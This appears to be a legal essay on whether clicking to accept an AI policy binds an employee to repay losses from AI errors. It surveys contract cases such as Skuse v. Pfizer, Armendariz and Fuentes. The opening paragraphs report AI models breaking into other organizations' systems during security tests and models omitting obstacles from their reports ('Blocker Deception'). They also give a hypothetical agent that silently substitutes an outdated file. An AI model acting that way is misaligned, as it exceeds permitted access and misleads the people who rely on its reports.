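Even a developer looking for failures can miss one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did. The scan missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth break-in, from January 2026, and Anthropic didn't discover it until August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad, which suggests such cases are rare. But Anthropic had the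 complete records and used its own AI to help read them, while a user may see only the finished document.

For a worker whose job is to check an AI tool's work, the more ordinary danger is that the tool doesn't mention what went wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that its new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office tasks. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the models, covers this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". OpenAI found that extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, made these omissions much less common, so whoever sets up the tool has some control over the problem.

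An omission like this could easily cause the analyst's loss. Suppose the agent can't open the file with this year's premiums, uses last year's instead, and doesn't mention it. The totals add up, and each figure looks plausible because it was correct a year ago. If the agent had reported the missing file, she would have known what to check. Without the report, she can find the mistake only by comparing the figures with the original file, and if she has to do that every time, the agent saves her very little work.

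A general warning that AI makes mistakes is enough to justify asking the analyst to be careful, but it is a much less convincing basis for making her pay for those mistakes. An employer might reply that she knew of the risk in general terms, and that people accept imperfectly known risks whenever they drive a car. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks consent requires a full list of possible failures. But a driver can look up accident rates and buy insurance priced on them, while the analyst has only a sentence telling her to check.

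Her employer could give her better information, such as how many figures reviewers corrected last quarter, how large the errors were, and which files the agent had failed to open. It could also give her access to the agent's log. This information would go out of date because vendors often replace their models. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that early testers complained that the new models ended some tasks too soon, and that OpenAI thought some of the testers had missed last-minute improvements. If even professional reviewers can end up judging a version that has already changed, an analyst who ticked the box in March has little idea what she is vouching for in November.

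## When a click or staying in the job counts as agreement

In contract law, it usually makes no difference that the analyst could not know what she was vouching for. Under the objective theory of contract, a person agrees to terms if her words and actions would lead a reasonable person to believe that she has, whatever she privately thinks. In *David Levin v. Prime Communications Inc. and AT&T* (2026), a case about an employee's clicks, the Pennsylvania Superior Court repeated the usual rule that judges look for "outward and objective manifestations of assent" and disregard a party's undisclosed intentions.

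Without such a rule, an employer with 5,000 staff would have to prove what each of them was thinking, and anyone could escape an inconvenient term by saying she had skipped it. The duty to read follows from the same idea. According to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Amy Skuse v. Pfizer, Inc* (2020), people who sign a contract without reading it are generally still bound by it. The recruiters who spent two seconds on the non-compete page could not have escaped the clause merely by proving how little time they spent there.

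The theory can also work against employers. If an employer writes "acknowledge" where it could have written "agree", or tells staff that a handbook is not a contract, a court will ask how a reasonable employee would understand those words. It will give the employer's unspoken intention to create a binding promise no more weight than an employee's unspoken refusal.

### Links, buttons and checkboxes

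Courts have decided when a click counts as agreement mostly in consumer cases. Typically, a customer sues a company, and the company responds that its online terms contain an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a judge or jury. The court must then decide whether the customer accepted the terms. An employee who opens a personal AI account is also a consumer, so the same tests help determine whether an indemnity she never saw binds her.

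Courts routinely enforce clickwrap, where the user must click a button or tick a box to accept the terms before continuing. They are more reluctant to enforce browsewrap, where a website merely links to its terms and its owner treats any use of the site as acceptance. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people could download Netscape's software without seeing a licence agreement or any mention of one. A federal trial court found that they had not agreed to the licence, because all they had done was download the software. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, affirmed.

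Many sign-up screens link to the terms without making the user tick a separate box to accept them. In *Meyer v. Uber* (2017), the Second Circuit held that a passenger had accepted Uber's terms by registering on such a screen. The notice below the button was easy to see and stated that creating an account meant agreeing to the linked terms.

The Ninth Circuit's *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022) turned this approach into a two-step test. Unless the company can show that the consumer actually knew about the terms, it must have given reasonably conspicuous notice of them, and the consumer must have taken an action, "such as clicking a button or checking a box", that unambiguously shows assent (quoted by the law firm Severson & Werson).

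A company can fail to give proper notice or fail to obtain assent. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), a woman went through a landing page and three further screens to buy a subscription from ClassPass, which sells access to fitness classes. The Ninth Circuit found that neither the landing page nor the first screen gave conspicuous notice of the terms. Even if the other two screens gave such notice, nothing she did on them unambiguously showed assent. Fenwick's *That's a Wrap* explains that the notice was in small gray type outside the natural path through the sign-up. Its wording also did not match the button's, so a person who clicked "Continue" had not obviously done what the notice called "signing up".

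Two months later, the Ninth Circuit applied the same test to another website in *Godun v. JustAnswer* (2025) and again found no contract. The Eleventh Circuit has since refused to enforce terms behind a small gray link on a page dominated by two large red buttons, according to Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026).

In Pennsylvania, even ticking a box may not bind a consumer to arbitrate. Sara (2026) describes *Duffy v. Tatum*, in which a man booking movers had to tick a box labelled "By checking this box I accept the Dolly Terms of Service." The Pennsylvania Superior Court still refused to send him to arbitration, focusing on whether the box gave him reasonably obvious notice that he was giving up a jury trial. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Pennsylvania Courts Raise the Bar for Clickwrap Arbitration Clauses* (2026) reports that the same court ruled against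 a company in July 2026 for a similar reason. In another case, a company mentioned arbitration in bold on the first page of its linked terms, but according to Montgomery McCracken's *The Chilutti Test Returns*, this did not help because users could register without opening the link.

An employer can meet the notice requirement much more easily than a website can. It can email the policy to all staff, require them to open it and test them on it, which may prove actual knowledge. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's wording, under which staff accept an AI policy by using AI, would be weak on an intranet page that nobody visits but much stronger after a compulsory course. Disputes at work therefore tend to be about what the employee did and what the employer had told her those actions would mean.

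### Skuse v. Pfizer

Amy Skuse joined Pfizer in 2012 as a flight attendant on its corporate planes. On May 5, 2016, the company emailed its staff a link to a five-page arbitration agreement and a page of frequently asked questions. One question was "Do I have to agree to this?" Pfizer answered that the agreement was a condition of continued employment and would bind anyone still working there 60 days after receiving it. Employees could not change the terms. Pfizer encouraged those with legal questions to consult their own lawyers.

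Pfizer also assigned about 28,540 employees a four-slide module on its training system. It used the first slide to tell them that they would be asked to acknowledge receipt of the agreement, and the second to explain how to open the document. The third began "I understand that I must agree" and repeated the 60-day rule, which would apply "even if I do not click here". Below this was a button marked "CLICK HERE to acknowledge". On the last slide, Pfizer thanked employees for reviewing the agreement.

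Pfizer's records showed that Skuse completed the module at 7:33 p.m. on June 9. She kept working at the company for more than a year. Pfizer dismissed her in August 2017, after she refused a yellow fever vaccine because it contained animal products. Skuse, a Buddhist, sued for religious discrimination, and Pfizer asked the court to send her claim to arbitration.

Skuse had sworn she never saw the email or the agreement. Proving this would have taken depositions and computer experts, so her lawyer asked the judge to assume she had received the email and seen the screen. The only remaining issue was whether receiving the email, seeing the screen and staying in her job amounted to agreement, and the trial judge thought it did.

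The appeal court disagreed in *Amy Skuse vs. Pfizer, Inc* (New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division, 2019). Judge Jack Sabatino began with the volume of office email, citing a figure of 121 messages sent and received a day in 2014. He wrote that people cope by skimming and often ignore links. He also objected to the word "training", which he thought suited learning to process a travel voucher but not giving up the right to sue.

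Sabatino's main objection was that Pfizer's button obtained only an acknowledgment. Under an earlier New Jersey case, *Leodori v. CIGNA* (2003), an employee waives the right to sue only through "an explicit, affirmative agreement". Leodori had signed a form confirming that he had received a handbook, but he was free to sue because he had not signed another form that would have committed him to arbitration. Sabatino remarked that a person can likewise acknowledge the high price of a car without agreeing to pay it. Pfizer could have solved the problem with a button that read "Click here to convey your agreement". He called the 60-day rule "consent by default" and held that it could not replace the missing agreement.

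The New Jersey Supreme Court reversed this decision five to one. Justice Anne Patterson accepted that people get too much email, but said this did not excuse them from reading a contract. Pfizer had also required everyone to complete the module. She agreed that "training" was the wrong word, but the content made clear that this was not a routine course.

Patterson distinguished *Leodori* on two grounds. First, CIGNA had chosen a signature as the way to accept and never got one, whereas Pfizer had chosen continued employment, and Skuse had stayed in her job. Second, Leodori's acknowledgment did not mention arbitration, but the text above Skuse's button did, and it said that if she stayed, she would count as having "consented to, ratified and accepted" the agreement. Patterson warned that the word "acknowledge" could be vague or misleading in another setting.

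Chief Justice Stuart Rabner dissented. Pfizer had told employees they would be acknowledging receipt, and he would have held the company to those words. He wrote that he had received and reviewed the majority's opinion and acknowledged its position, but that this did not mean he agreed with it. In his view, Pfizer also could not solve the problem by announcing in advance that silence would count as agreement, because "one side cannot simply declare that the other agrees". He feared that employers would stop asking for agreement at all.

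Rabner seems right about the button, but the majority's decision did not depend much on it, since Pfizer had said the agreement would take effect whether or not anyone clicked. Sabatino had made the same point as a criticism, saying that the click was redundant after 60 days. *Skuse* is therefore mainly about staying in a job after a clear warning.

The judges disagreed much less about freedom than about wording. Patterson observed that Skuse could have left Pfizer if she found arbitration unacceptable. Sabatino assumed that an employer could dismiss an at-will employee who refused, and suspected that very few would refuse if they knew this. His "agree" button would have made the choice clearer without making it any easier to say no. (Justice Barry Albin, who joined in the result, thought that a future court might have to decide whether such clauses are fair when a whole industry imposes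 them.)

### Proving who clicked

In *Levin*, the Pennsylvania case from June 2026, the wording was better but the evidence was worse. David Levin, who worked for Prime Communications, sued it and AT&T for breach of an employment agreement, among other things. Prime said he had accepted arbitration agreements in 2019 and 2022, but he said he had never signed one.

Levin's signature line was blank on Prime's copy of the 2022 agreement. But Shanesta Jacobs, Prime's associate director of human resources, declared that he had logged in with his own username and password, opened the document, ticked a box beside "acknowledge" and pressed a button marked "Acknowledge Policy". On the same screen, he would have seen a statement that by clicking the box he was signing the agreement. The statement included the words "I acknowledge, accept and agree to be bound" and described the document as an enforceable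 contract. For the 2019 agreement, Jacobs said, he had ticked a box labelled "I agree".

The trial judge refused to consider her declaration because the agreement, in the judge's view, had to be judged from the document alone. The Superior Court held that this was wrong. Under Pennsylvania's Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an electronic signature can be a process, such as clicking through a screen, if a person completes it intending to sign. An employer can use any evidence to show who completed the process, including evidence of how secure its login system is. If Jacobs's account was true, Levin had agreed both times, even though the 2022 button was marked "acknowledge". The court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether Levin had clicked.

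In a footnote, the court said *Duffy* did not change the result, partly because *Duffy* concerned a purchase and not a job. That distinction seems weak, because an employee whose livelihood is at stake should get at least as plain a warning as a man booking a removal van. The results may be easier to reconcile based on what each user was shown, since Prime's screen mentioned arbitration and Dolly's checkbox did not.

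Perkins Coie's *Arizona District Court Underscores the Importance of Robust E-Signature Authentication* describes an employer with stronger evidence. In *Parrish v. Vulcan Materials* (2025), an employee suing Vulcan over his wages denied signing an arbitration agreement when he was hired. The signed copy contained his name, Social Security number, date of birth and ZIP code, and the system had recorded the IP address, which identifies an internet connection. He had chosen a password that Vulcan could not retrieve. According to the log, someone completed the agreement and then his employment eligibility and beneficiary forms the same evening. Vulcan's practice was to withdraw offers from new hires who did not sign. The court found that he had signed the agreement, and it ordered arbitration.

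An employer can lose if such records have gaps. AALRR's *Authentication of Electronic Signatures* describes a case in which an employee named Garcia had signed five other documents, each with a password and an IP address beneath the signature. The arbitration agreement had neither, and the employer failed to prove that the signature was hers. Carlton Fields' *Sixth Circuit Holds Validity of Employee’s Electronic Signature Creates Issue of Fact* reports that, in a case against Papa John's, a federal appeals court reversed an order for arbitration because the parties still disputed whether a delivery driver had signed electronically.

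None of this would help the analyst, who doesn't deny clicking, but it could help a colleague whose manager clicked through the AI policy for everyone to meet a deadline. Even with proof of the click, the employer must still show what was on the screen at the time, so an employer that rewords its AI policy every few months should keep each version.

### Staying in the job

An employer without a signature may argue that an employee accepted new terms by turning up for work. Whether this argument succeeds depends heavily on what the employer said beforehand. In *Harris v. TAP Worldwide* (2016), a California case, the employer had written that anyone who kept working after a set date would be "deemed" to have accepted its arbitration terms. The court held the employee to them, saying he could not "have it both ways" by taking the job while rejecting one of its express conditions.

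An employee who objects but stays in the job may still be treated as having agreed. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) describes a 2019 California decision in which a woman refused to sign an arbitration agreement but kept working after her employer told her that continuing would count as acceptance. The majority held that she had accepted. A dissenting judge thought her open refusal proved she had not, and most people would surely see it that way. The majority's answer must be that the employer had ended its offer of a job on the old terms, so she could not keep working under them.

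Without that kind of warning, continued work is much weaker evidence of agreement. An employee who gets a new policy and comes in the next day may just be doing the job she already had. In *Mendoza v. Trans Valley Transport* (2022), the California Court of Appeal found no contract, express or implied, where an employee received a handbook containing an arbitration policy and kept working.

Acceptance alone does not ordinarily make a contract under American law, which also requires consideration, meaning that each side gives or promises something in exchange. The usual argument is that an employer who could dismiss a worker today gives her something by keeping her on. The New Jersey Supreme Court repeated in *Skuse* that continued employment can be consideration for some employment agreements. But the employer has promised nothing and may dismiss her tomorrow. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court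 held in *Socko v. Mid-Atlantic Systems* (2015) that a non-compete signed after hiring needs some new benefit, such as a raise or a promotion.

Continued employment cannot count as agreement once the job has ended. Buchalter's *Turner v. All American Healthcare Services, Inc* (2025) describes a California worker who had resigned months before she clicked to accept an arbitration agreement, which appeared when she opened a mobile app for another reason. The court found neither consideration nor mutual assent.

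Consideration may be harder to find for the analyst's statement than for Skuse's agreement. Pfizer gave up its own right to take covered disputes with employees to court, so each side received a promise from the other. The sentence beside the analyst's box contains no promise from her employer. This may not matter in a state that accepts continued employment as consideration. If a court requires something new in exchange, the employer would have to point to a bonus, a raise or a promise of its own.

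### "Not a contract"

Employers have good reason to deny that their handbooks are contracts. In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (1985), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that an employee might enforce a promise of job security in a company manual unless the company had included a clear disclaimer. Disclaimers like the one in the Proskauer lawyers' AI template guard against such claims, but they can also make it harder for the employer to enforce the handbook.

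The best illustration is the California Court of Appeal's *Esparza v. Sand & Sea, Inc.* (2016). On her first day at the Shore Hotel, January Esparza received a 52-page handbook. Pages three and four contained an agreement to arbitrate, printed all in capitals and written in the first person. But in a welcome letter at the front, the hotel said the handbook was "not intended to be a contract (express or implied)" or to create "any legally enforceable obligations". Esparza signed an acknowledgment that she had received the handbook and was expected to read it within a week. She later sued the hotel for sexual harassment.

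The hotel argued that its letter ruled out only a contract of employment, leaving the arbitration agreement intact. The court read the letter literally and noted that its wording covered "any" obligation. Any ambiguity would count against the hotel, which had drafted the letter. The acknowledgment did not help the hotel either. It listed arbitration among the hotel's policies but did not state that Esparza agreed to it, and it showed that she had not yet read the handbook. The court saw no basis for assuming that she had agreed to terms she had not read.

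That last point is consistent with the duty to read, which assumes that a person had a chance to read before she signed. Esparza's form recorded that she would do her reading afterwards. The hotel also argued that she had accepted by staying beyond the week. The court rejected this because the hotel, unlike the employer in *Harris*, had never told her that staying would count as acceptance.

California courts have since reached similar results. Midpage's *Carrion v. Sunset Services Holdings* (2025) summarizes a case the employer lost, in which a worker had electronically signed an acknowledgment that mentioned arbitration, but the handbook included the words "not a contract". AALRR's *California Court Strikes Down Arbitration Clause in Employee Handbook* describes an earlier case in which the court told the employer that it could not "have it both ways". That employer had also reserved the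 right to change its handbook at any time, which the court found made its promise to arbitrate illusory. Other California courts have accepted such a power if the employer uses it fairly and in good faith.

Employers sometimes win these cases. CDF Labor Law's *Employer Strikes Gold* (2025) reports that an appeal court reversed a ruling against a mining company whose arbitration agreement was in its handbook. According to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), another California court found in April 2026 that a care home and its employee had clearly agreed to arbitrate, despite minor ambiguities in the documents. A disclaimer is strong evidence against a contract, but a judge will read it together with everything else the employee signed.

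The wording of a disclaimer can therefore matter. The acknowledgment in the Proskauer lawyers' template states that the AI policy "is not an employment contract", which is narrower than the hotel's letter. An employer using the template could argue that it ruled out only a promise of continued employment. The worker could reply that Esparza's acknowledgment also referred only to a contract "of employment", and the court still counted that phrase against the hotel. But the hotel also had the much broader letter, so the worker's case would be somewhat weaker than Esparza's.

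An employer can avoid the problem by putting the agreement in a separate document, as California Employment Law Report's *Avoid Placing Arbitration Agreements in Employee Handbooks* (2022) recommends. That should be easy for an employer that intends its staff to repay losses. If the employer leaves the sentence in a policy it can rewrite at any time, an employee has some reason to think the sentence is only a policy, not an agreement.

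### From arbitration to AI statements

Nearly all the workplace rulings above concern arbitration clauses, and none concerns an AI policy. They are still useful because federal law requires courts to treat arbitration agreements like other contracts. In principle, courts decide whether a click or continued work formed an arbitration agreement by the same rules they would apply to any other agreement with an employee.

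A promise to repay $120,000, though, shifts the loss to the employee, while an arbitration clause changes only who decides a dispute. Skuse could still bring her discrimination claim before an arbitrator, and might have won. Federal and state policy also favours arbitration, but no comparable policy favours making employees insure their employers. A judge who overlooked a poorly labelled button in *Skuse* might be less forgiving if the result were a large debt.

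New Jersey's clarity requirement should also apply to some AI statements, because its courts apply it to waivers of rights "whether in an arbitration or other clause". If the analyst's employer claimed that she had released it from liability for harm the agent did to her, it would probably have to point to wording that made this plain to her. The rule applies less clearly to a repayment promise, which creates a debt rather than waiving a right. Still, it would be odd to require unmistakable wording before an employee gives up a jury but accept vague wording before she gives up more than a year's salary.

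An employer does not need a contract for much of what an AI policy does. Sabatino noted that his ruling did not stop employers from emailing policies to staff and asking for acknowledgment, and Rabner accepted that Pfizer could set and enforce lawful policies without anyone's agreement. The analyst's employer can therefore require her to check figures on its authority alone.

To make her pay, the employer would have to show that a reasonable person would read "solely responsible for accuracy" as a promise to cover the employer's losses. She could answer that the words describe her work and that any doubt about their meaning should count against whoever wrote them. Staying in the job would add little to the employer's case, because nobody told her that staying would commit her to repay anything.

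The employer could remove most of these doubts by copying Prime's screen. It could state that by clicking she signs a binding contract to repay any loss from a figure she fails to correct, give an example in dollars, and offer a bonus in exchange. She would then find it very hard to deny agreeing. Her best remaining argument would be that a court should not enforce such a term against an employee who could not negotiate it.

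## Standard-form contracts and terms courts refuse to enforce

The analyst could not negotiate the sentence beside her checkbox, just as people cannot negotiate most of the contracts they sign. Lawyers use the term "adhesion contract" for a standard form that the stronger party offers on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. American scholars have argued since at least the 1940s about why courts should hold people to these contracts, and judges have developed a test for identifying the terms they will not enforce.

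### Private power and blanket assent

Friedrich Kessler's *Contracts of Adhesion* (1943) argued that freedom of contract made sense where two parties of similar strength bargained over terms. Someone who needs insurance rarely bargains, and she can't shop around for better terms, either because the insurer has a monopoly or because its competitors all use the same clauses. Kessler called her agreement "a subjection more or less voluntary" to terms she may barely understand. He thought large companies were in effect making law for their customers, and he compared the result to a new feudal order.

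He accepted that standard forms could lower costs for everyone, and he did not want courts to throw them out. But he objected that judges who disliked an insurance clause would declare it ambiguous and read it against the insurer, while insisting that they had left freedom of contract alone. He wanted them to ask openly what the weaker party could legitimately expect. An analyst who prepares benefits figures can expect a reprimand for carelessness, but she would hardly expect to have to cover her employer's losses.

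Karl Llewellyn, the chief drafter of the Uniform Commercial Code, argued in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960) that a person who signs a form without reading it assents specifically only to the few terms she bargained over and to the general type of deal. She also gives a "blanket assent" to the rest of the form, provided its terms are not unreasonable or indecent and do not undercut what she bargained for.

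This describes an ordinary hiring quite well. The analyst may have negotiated her salary and accepted the expenses policy unread. Her blanket assent easily covers a duty to check figures, but not a promise to repay $120,000, which could wipe out the salary she negotiated. Still, blanket assent is partly a fiction too. The recruiters who spent two seconds on the non-compete page formed no view about whether its terms were reasonable. A judge has to decide that, with very little help from the signer's state of mind.

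### Terms that nobody expects

Todd Rakoff (1983) concluded that signing a form is too weak a reason to enforce most of its terms. Customers compare visible terms such as the price, so competition keeps those in check, but few customers know about the rest. Rakoff would presume these invisible terms unenforceable and apply the law's ordinary rules instead, unless the company could justify departing from them. In the analyst's case, the $120,000 loss would then fall on whoever would legally bear it if she had not clicked.

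Rakoff's definition of adhesion contracts covers people whose main obligation is to pay money, whereas a worker's main obligation is to work. His argument still partly applies to jobs, since applicants compare salaries but almost never compare AI policies. But employers constantly have to give new instructions, and a presumption against every instruction that staff had not read would be unworkable.

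American courts have not adopted Rakoff's presumption. Section 211 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts has a milder rule, under which a person who signs a standard form ordinarily adopts all of it, whether or not she has read it. A term is excluded if the other party has reason to believe she would not have signed had she known the form included it. According to the official commentary, signs of this include that the term is bizarre or oppressive, that it largely negates something the parties specifically agreed to, or that it defeats the main purpose of the deal. Courts have applied the rule mostly to insurance policies, and Arizona's courts have been the most receptive to it.

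Under Section 211, evidence about what staff expect could matter a great deal. If the analyst's employer had run the kind of survey Ayres and Schwartz proposed and found that 45 of its 50 analysts expected only a warning, it could hardly deny knowing that they did not expect a debt. An employer that never asked could deny this more easily, which gives employers a reason not to ask. The rule would help the analyst much less if the repayment promise stood alone in large type, because she would struggle to claim she had not known about it.

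Margaret Jane Radin's *Boilerplate* (2013) is more hostile to standard forms. Radin argues that calling it consent when people click past a form degrades the idea of consent, and that a company which puts the same waiver in millions of forms has in effect repealed rights that a legislature enacted. She wants courts to consider how important the right is, how good the consent was, and how widely the waiver has spread. On her view, one odd clause at a small firm matters little, but if every large employer made its staff liable for AI errors, employers would have changed employment law without a vote. Justice Albin had a similar worry about industry-wide arbitration clauses in *Skuse*.

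### What standard forms save

Defenders of standard forms reply that individual negotiation would be worse. An employer with 5,000 staff can't negotiate 5,000 AI policies, and its managers couldn't remember who had agreed to what. Lawyers draft a form once, and after a court has interpreted it, everybody who uses it knows what it means. A uniform offer may also protect weak negotiators, since a shy junior employee gets the same terms as a more assertive colleague. The US Supreme Court relied partly on cost savings in *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), when it enforced a cruise-ticket clause requiring passengers to sue in Florida. It reasoned that passengers would benefit through lower fares.

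This is a good argument for having a form, but not for any particular term in it. An AI policy with a duty to check costs no more to draft than the same policy with a promise to repay. The promise saves the employer money by moving a loss to the worker.

A contract is not void merely because it is a contract of adhesion. If it were, nearly every phone contract and job offer would be void. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services, Inc.* (2000), a court that finds an adhesion contract must then look for another defect, such as a term that is outside the weaker party's reasonable expectations or unduly oppressive.

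### The sliding scale

Unconscionability has a procedural part, about how the parties made the deal, and a substantive part, about its terms. On the procedural side, judges look for oppression, where the weaker party had no real choice or chance to negotiate, and surprise, where the stronger party hid the term. On the substantive side, they look for overly harsh or one-sided terms. In California, a worker who wants to escape a term must prove some of each, but courts weigh the two on what lawyers call a sliding scale. The more oppression or surprise she proves, the less unfairness she has to show in the terms, and vice versa.

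*Armendariz* is the leading case. Marybeth Armendariz and Dolores Olague-Rodgers each earned $38,000 a year as supervisors. They had signed a clause that required them to arbitrate any claim over their dismissal and limited what they could win to the wages lost between dismissal and the arbitrator's award. After the company eliminated their jobs in 1996, they sued, alleging that it had dismissed them for being heterosexual.

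The court quickly found that the agreement was a contract of adhesion, because the company had imposed the clause as a condition of employment and allowed no negotiation. It acknowledged that most applicants can't afford to turn down a job over an arbitration clause, but held that employers may require arbitration of discrimination claims if the process provides a neutral arbitrator, enough access to evidence, a written decision and limits on what the employee pays.

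The company lost because its agreement required employees to arbitrate their claims over dismissal but did not require the company to arbitrate its claims against them. The agreement also limited damages, which took away remedies that anti-discrimination law provides. The company later offered to make arbitration mutual and allow full remedies, but the agreement was still unenforceable because California law judges a contract as it stood when the parties made it. By the same reasoning, an employer whose form entitles it to the whole $120,000 can't make the form fair by offering, after the error, to settle for $10,000.

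This rule could also hurt the analyst. If the terms were fair for the agent she used in March, her employer might argue that they stayed fair after it switched her to a less reliable agent in October. She could reply that terms covering any tool the employer later chose were unfair from the start.

California courts decide many more unconscionability cases than other states' courts and invoke the sliding scale far more often, according to *Sliding Scales of Justice*, a student note in the *California Law Review*. They have seldom discussed why they use it. One plausible reason is that unfairness in how a term was obtained and harshness in the term itself are evidence of each other. An employer that hides a term may have expected people to object to it, and a very harsh term suggests that whoever signed it had little choice. Not every state requires both. In *Adler v. Fred Lind Manor* (2004),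 Washington State's highest court held that a term can be harsh enough to be unenforceable even if the employer obtained it fairly.

### Three or four minutes with a porter

In *Armendariz*, the terms were bad enough that the court needed little evidence about the signing. *OTO, L.L.C. v. Kho* (2019) depended more on how the worker signed. Ken Kho had worked for three years as a service technician at a Toyota dealership in Oakland when a porter from human resources brought him several documents. The porter waited while he signed them, which took three or four minutes. Nobody explained the documents or gave him a copy. The dealership paid Kho by the job, so time spent reading would have reduced his pay.

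One document contained an arbitration clause in a single 51-line paragraph, in type that Kho measured at 7 points and the dealership at 8.5. Justice Carol Corrigan, writing for six of the seven judges, listed the main circumstances that show oppression: how much time the person had, what pressure the other side applied, how long and complex the document was, how educated and experienced the person was, and whether a lawyer helped. Kho's case was extreme on nearly all of them. By signing, Kho also attested that he had read and understood the agreement, but Corrigan thought this statement "appears formulaic rather than informed". An employer that relies on a similar acknowledgment should therefore be able to show that staff had time to read what they signed.

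Corrigan also treated the fear of losing a job as a form of pressure, for existing employees as well as applicants. People who have held a job for a long time come to rely on it, and sudden dismissal can disrupt their lives. American courts seldom accept a lawful threat of dismissal as duress, but here it counts in the worker's favour, though it isn't enough on its own to win the case. She also doesn't have to prove that she tried to negotiate, which matters because few workers do.

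The terms were only somewhat unfair. Without the agreement, Kho could have taken a claim for unpaid wages to an informal hearing run by California's Labor Commissioner without needing a lawyer. The agreement replaced this with arbitration before a retired judge under most of the formal rules of a civil trial, and it did not explain how to start one. Corrigan called the fairness of this exchange a close question and said the same terms might be enforceable if an employer had obtained agreement to them less coercively. The court refused to enforce them given how Kho had signed.

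Justice Ming Chin dissented, partly because he thought the majority was violating federal law by discriminating against arbitration. An employer could not use that objection to defend a promise to repay AI losses, because federal arbitration law does not protect such promises.

### Fuentes v. Empire Nissan

Evangelina Yanez Fuentes's paragraph was even harder to read than Kho's. When she applied for a sales job at Empire Nissan, a California dealership, she signed a one-page "Applicant Statement and Agreement" that repeated photocopying had blurred. *You Can't Sign What You Can't Read* (2026), by her lawyers at Clarkson Law Firm, describes 900 words in three vertical inches, including one sentence of 214 words.

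The worker had less than five minutes to review the packet (Axelrad, 2026, *California Supreme Court*). The dealership told her to hurry because the drug-testing facility was about to close. *California Supreme Court weighs whether an unreadable arbitration agreement can bind workers* (Williamson and Oguntula, 2026) reports that the dealership did not tell her the packet included an arbitration agreement, did not give her a copy, and gave her no chance to ask questions. However, the law firm WSHB writes that the dealership invited her to ask questions.

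About three years later, the dealership fired her after a medical leave. She sued, and the dealership asked the court to send her claims to arbitration. The trial judge refused, finding a very high degree of procedural unconscionability and a low to moderate degree of substantive unconscionability, based partly on the print. The Court of Appeal reversed, two to one. It held that unreadable print is a defect in how the parties made the agreement, so a judge should not count it again as an unfair term.

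In February 2026, the California Supreme Court agreed with the Court of Appeal that small or poor print alone does not make "an otherwise fair and mutual term" substantively unfair. The court's earlier decisions had caused some of the confusion by listing "fine-print terms" among the signs of substantive unfairness. JD Supra's *Tiny Fonts, Narrow Holding* reports that Justice Joshua Groban, writing for a majority of six, explained that this phrase meant terms "both hidden and unfavorable to the nondrafting party".

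The distinction matters most where a term is fair. Suppose Fuentes's agreement had treated both sides alike and made the dealership pay for the arbitration. If a judge could count the blurred print twice, the print could stand in for an unfair term, and the agreement could fail even though its terms were fair. After *Fuentes*, the agreement would survive an unconscionability defence however badly the dealership had behaved while she was signing.

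But the court did not order arbitration. Because the signing had been so oppressive, it said, judges must examine the terms closely, and even a low degree of unfairness could be enough to make them unenforceable. The most likely source of unfairness was two confidentiality agreements that Fuentes signed after she started work. These allowed the dealership to take "legal action" if she revealed its secrets, without specifying whether that meant going to court or to arbitration. Sheppard Mullin's *California Supreme Court Warns That Confidentiality Agreements May Undermine Arbitration Agreements* explains that if "legal action" meant a lawsuit, the dealership could take its own likely claims to court while Fuentes had to arbitrate all of hers, much as in *Armendariz*.

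The Court of Appeal had resolved this ambiguity for the dealership, on the principle that the law favours arbitration. GMSR's *Fuentes v. Empire Nissan, Inc* reproduces the Supreme Court's conclusion that this was a mistake, and that judges should treat an arbitration agreement like any other contract and read ambiguous terms against the party that drafted them. The first agreement also required any change to be in writing and signed by the company's president, but the copies of the confidentiality agreements in the record lacked his signature (California Workplace Law Blog, 2026).

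The Supreme Court sent the case back to the trial court to reconsider the terms and to decide whether Fuentes had formed a contract. Her lawyers' title, *You Can't Sign What You Can't Read*, therefore overstates the ruling. Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero agreed about the print but dissented because she would have ordered arbitration at once. She objected that the parties had litigated for over five years and were "no closer to a resolution of their dispute", as quoted in At the Lectern's *Supreme Court says an illegible contract term might not defeat arbitrability* (2026). This is a fair criticism of the doctrine as well as the ruling, because a test that depends on every circumstance of a signing takes a long time to apply, and few dismissed workers can wait five years to learn which forum will hear their case.

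The second half of *Fuentes* is more useful to the analyst than the first, because her statement is clearly legible. But if her employer asked her to hurry, a court would examine what she signed more closely and would read "solely responsible" against the employer. It could also read the statement together with her other paperwork. If an AI policy let the company sue her in court over AI errors, while another agreement made her arbitrate every complaint about the AI, the combination would raise the same problem as the two sets of documents in *Fuentes*. Seyfarth's *California High Court Says Contract Illegibility Warrants Increased Substantive Scrutiny* (2026) advises employers to check for such accidental conflicts.

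### Uber v. Heller

Clicking to accept a contract can be as oppressive as signing one in a rush. Before David Heller could deliver food for UberEats in Ontario, he had to click to accept a long standard contract that he had no power to negotiate, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2020). The contract sent any legal dispute with Uber to mediation and then arbitration in the Netherlands. Heller would have had to pay US$14,500 in fees up front, close to his annual income, and the contract did not mention the fees.

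When Heller sued over employment rights he thought Uber owed its drivers, Uber tried to stop the lawsuit. Justices Rosalie Abella and Malcolm Rowe, writing for seven of the nine judges, held the arbitration clause invalid. Their test requires unequal bargaining power and an improvident bargain, meaning one that unduly favours the stronger party. A standard form does not by itself prove unequal bargaining power, but the stronger party need not have known that it was taking advantage. Arbitration that a driver can't realistically reach "amounts to no dispute resolution mechanism at all", the judges wrote in a passage quoted by the law firm Siskinds.

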